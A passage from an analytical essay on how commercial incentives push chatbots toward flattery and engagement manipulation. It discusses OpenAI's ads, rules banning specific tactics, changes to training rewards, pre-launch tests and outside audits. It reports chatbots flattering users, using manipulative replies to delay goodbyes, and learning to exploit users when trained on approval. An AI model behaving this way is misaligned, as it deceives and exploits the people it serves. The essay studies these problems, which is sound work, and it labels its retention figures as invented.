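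OpenAI replies that its income is diverse and that people will pay for a product they trust. In March 2026, it reported, without giving figures, that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. A low dismissal rate could also mean that people ignore them.

The comparison with Facebook currently overstates the pressure. Goutbeek notes that Meta earned 99% of its 2024 revenue from advertising. A billion dollars in ad revenue would have been less than 8% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. That is about a dollar a year for each of a billion weekly users, although many of them lived in countries without ads. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays $240 a year. OpenAI therefore gains far more by turning a free user into a subscriber than by showing a few more minutes of ads. Its stronger incentive is to make people value ChatGPT enough to pay for it, and flattery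 may help with that too.

The ban on ads near mental health topics also means that OpenAI earns no ad revenue from an emotional conversation while it lasts. The conversation may still contribute indirectly by making the user more attached to ChatGPT. Even an answer uninfluenced by ads can keep someone talking until the conversation reaches a topic where ads can appear. The promise not to optimize for time spent addresses this more directly than the separation of ads from answers, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

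### Whether technique rules change only the form of influence

A sceptic about technique rules could put the case like this:

- A company's revenue rises when people use its chatbot more or like it more.
- Optimization finds whatever raises use or approval.
- A technique rule removes some behaviours and leaves the objective in place.
- Substitutes for the forbidden behaviours are cheap.
- The rule therefore changes the form of influence more than its amount.

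The claim about revenue is true of advertising and companion apps, and partly true of subscriptions. It is weakest where customers pay for accuracy. Programmers and their employers, for example, need code that passes its tests, and flattery doesn't make up for code that fails. But business customers also include companies that buy access to a model for their companion apps, and they may want a chatbot that people find hard to leave.

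OpenAI argues more generally that its goals match its users', because people who get real help will subscribe "for the long haul". If so, honesty improves retention and the sceptic's first step does little harm. Kirk and colleagues offer some support. They found that the appeal of warmer chatbots had mostly faded by the end of a month, although users' sadness at parting had grown. But even if OpenAI is right about the long run, its tests may be too short to show it. Suppose a candid version of a chatbot keeps 87% of its users each month, while a flattering one keeps 90% a month for three months and then, as people discover that it praises everyone, only 80%. A three-month test would favour the flattering version, although the candid one would have kept more users after five months.

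| Months since the start | Users left with the candid version | Users left with the flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 90% |
| 3 | 66% | 73% |
| 5 | 50% | 47% |
| 12 | 19% | 10% |

A company that compared the two versions for one month, or even three, would release the flattering one and lose customers as a result. These rates are invented, and if flattery creates dependence, the flattering version might never fall behind.

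OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because of public ridicule, but it also brought back GPT-4o because users protested. A company's reputation seems to suffer when its model's flattery looks absurd, and just as quickly when the company takes away a warmth that people like.

The claim about optimization is too strong. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained on approval learned to exploit 2% of simulated users, but it had little else to optimize. Naveed and Fain's results also suggest that companies may have little approval left to gain from more flattery. The outcome of optimization also depends on what the company includes in the reward and considers when choosing between versions, so a company that ignores ad revenue in both removes a large part of the danger.

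A rule applied only to finished replies leaves the training objective unchanged, but it can have a larger effect if the company responds by changing the reward. With Wei and colleagues' penalty in the reward, the smaller of their models gained much less persuasiveness from training. This is also evidence against the sceptic's conclusion, because the penalty reduced the amount of influence as well as the penalised form of it, at least as measured by their judge.

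How much a company loses by switching to a substitute technique depends on which techniques the rule still allows. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues on replies to a user's goodbye allows a rough calculation, assuming that a company always uses the permitted reply that keeps people longest and that no new tactic appears.

| Replies banned | Longest average stay after a goodbye |
|---|---|
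| None | 98 seconds |
| Claims of hurt feelings and attempts to restrain the user | 98 seconds |
| Hints at something the user would miss | 63 seconds |
| Hints and attempts to restrain the user | 55 seconds |
| All five manipulative replies tested | 16 seconds |

Banning the two crudest tactics achieves nothing by this measure, because the hint works better than either. Banning the hint cuts the time users stay by about a third, and only banning all five tactics reduces it to the time they stay after a polite goodbye. The sceptic is therefore right about short lists of conspicuous techniques, which are the easiest for legislators to write. A broad rule such as China's, which forbids continuing the interaction after a user asks to leave, gives a company much less room to substitute one tactic for another.

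The time people spend with a chatbot is also a poor measure of harm. If a ban replaces a chatbot that celebrates hunger with one that says "one more thing", people are better off even if they stay just as long. A rule that makes the worst behaviour expensive is therefore worth having, whatever happens to total time spent. The maximum fine under the EU's ban on manipulation is 7% of turnover, which for OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $915 million, nearly a year of ad income at August's rate. No authority is known to have imposed one, so a company will give the figure less weight.

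The argument is therefore strongest when a narrow rule, enforced by checking finished replies, applies to a consumer product whose maker trains it on user approval or picks the versions that retain the most users. It is much weaker when the rule is broad and carries real penalties, or when customers can check the product's answers.

### Changing what training rewards

A company can also change the training objective, most simply by limiting approval signals. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback after the April update, but did not explain how. One option is to give approval less weight. Another is to use it only to choose between replies that are about equally good on other grounds. In the earlier invented example, the candid reply about the food stall scored 0.8 on the primary signal and the flattering one 0.6. If approval counted only for replies within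 0.1 of the best primary score, the flattering reply would lose regardless of how many thumbs-ups it received. This works only if the primary signal gives lower scores to replies that praise bad plans.

Meta's experiment gives an idea of what a company would lose by not training on users' approval. Without the heart score, Meta would have had fewer hearts but more helpful replies. A company that stopped training on approval could still use thumbs-downs to find errors. But if it kept choosing between finished versions by how often people came back, it would have removed only one of the two ways approval shapes a chatbot.

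Companies could instead judge replies by their later consequences. In 2025, researchers at Princeton University introduced a method for this called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers in a simulated marketplace. When shoppers rated the advice immediately, the chatbots learned to make products sound more suitable than they were. In the new method, the advice is rated only after a language model has simulated its consequences, such as the shopper buying a product and finding that it lacks a feature they need. Real people advised by the resulting chatbots reached their goals more often and were more satisfied than those advised by conventionally trained ones.

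The outcome of a purchase is easy to simulate, but nobody can simulate with confidence how a food stall or a marriage will turn out. A model that predicts too good an outcome would reward the same flattery as before. The alternative is to ask real users months later. That would delay training, miss people who had left or did not want to answer, and require the company to keep records linking personal conversations to what followed. OpenAI, which has said it is working on measures of long-term usefulness, would face these problems.

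Tests that can block a launch are cheaper. OpenAI promised them after the April update, and running a model on a few thousand prompts costs little compared with training it. Writing the prompts takes more effort, because a test needs many good ones to detect moderate changes. For example, suppose the old version endorses 40% of plans that experts consider unsound and the new one endorses 45%. With 100 plans, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven percentage points, so the test could not distinguish the versions. With 2,000 plans, that gap would shrink to about 1.6 points, and the test could detect the increase.

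A company gives up more when a version fails the test. Before the April update, a test with a pass mark would have required managers to forgo the higher return rate, or at least delay it while engineers retrained the model and competitors released theirs. Managers who can lower the pass mark under deadline pressure will be tempted to, so the promise is stronger if someone outside the product team must approve any exception.

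Outsiders could audit how a chatbot is developed as well as how it behaves. Goutbeek proposes independent assessments of companion chatbots modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Testers could do much of this with ordinary accounts, and a poor rating might drive customers away even where no law applied. But these tests, like crash tests, would examine only the finished product. To find out whether a company is trying to make users dependent, an auditor would have to see the reward signals and their weights, the results of A/B tests, and the reasons for choosing one version over another. The auditor might also ask for a version trained without the approval signal, for comparison.

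Such an audit would take up engineers' time and computing power, expose trade secrets to more people, and create documents that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand in court. But companies have begun to accept outside evaluators for other purposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a commitment to host outside evaluators on its own, as part of a plan to slow the development of the most advanced models, but to take the plan's other steps only if the whole industry does. Companies are likely to be similarly reluctant to act alone on engagement, because a company that gives up users' approval by itself risks losing them to a more flattering rival. An audit required of every company would remove much of that disadvantage.
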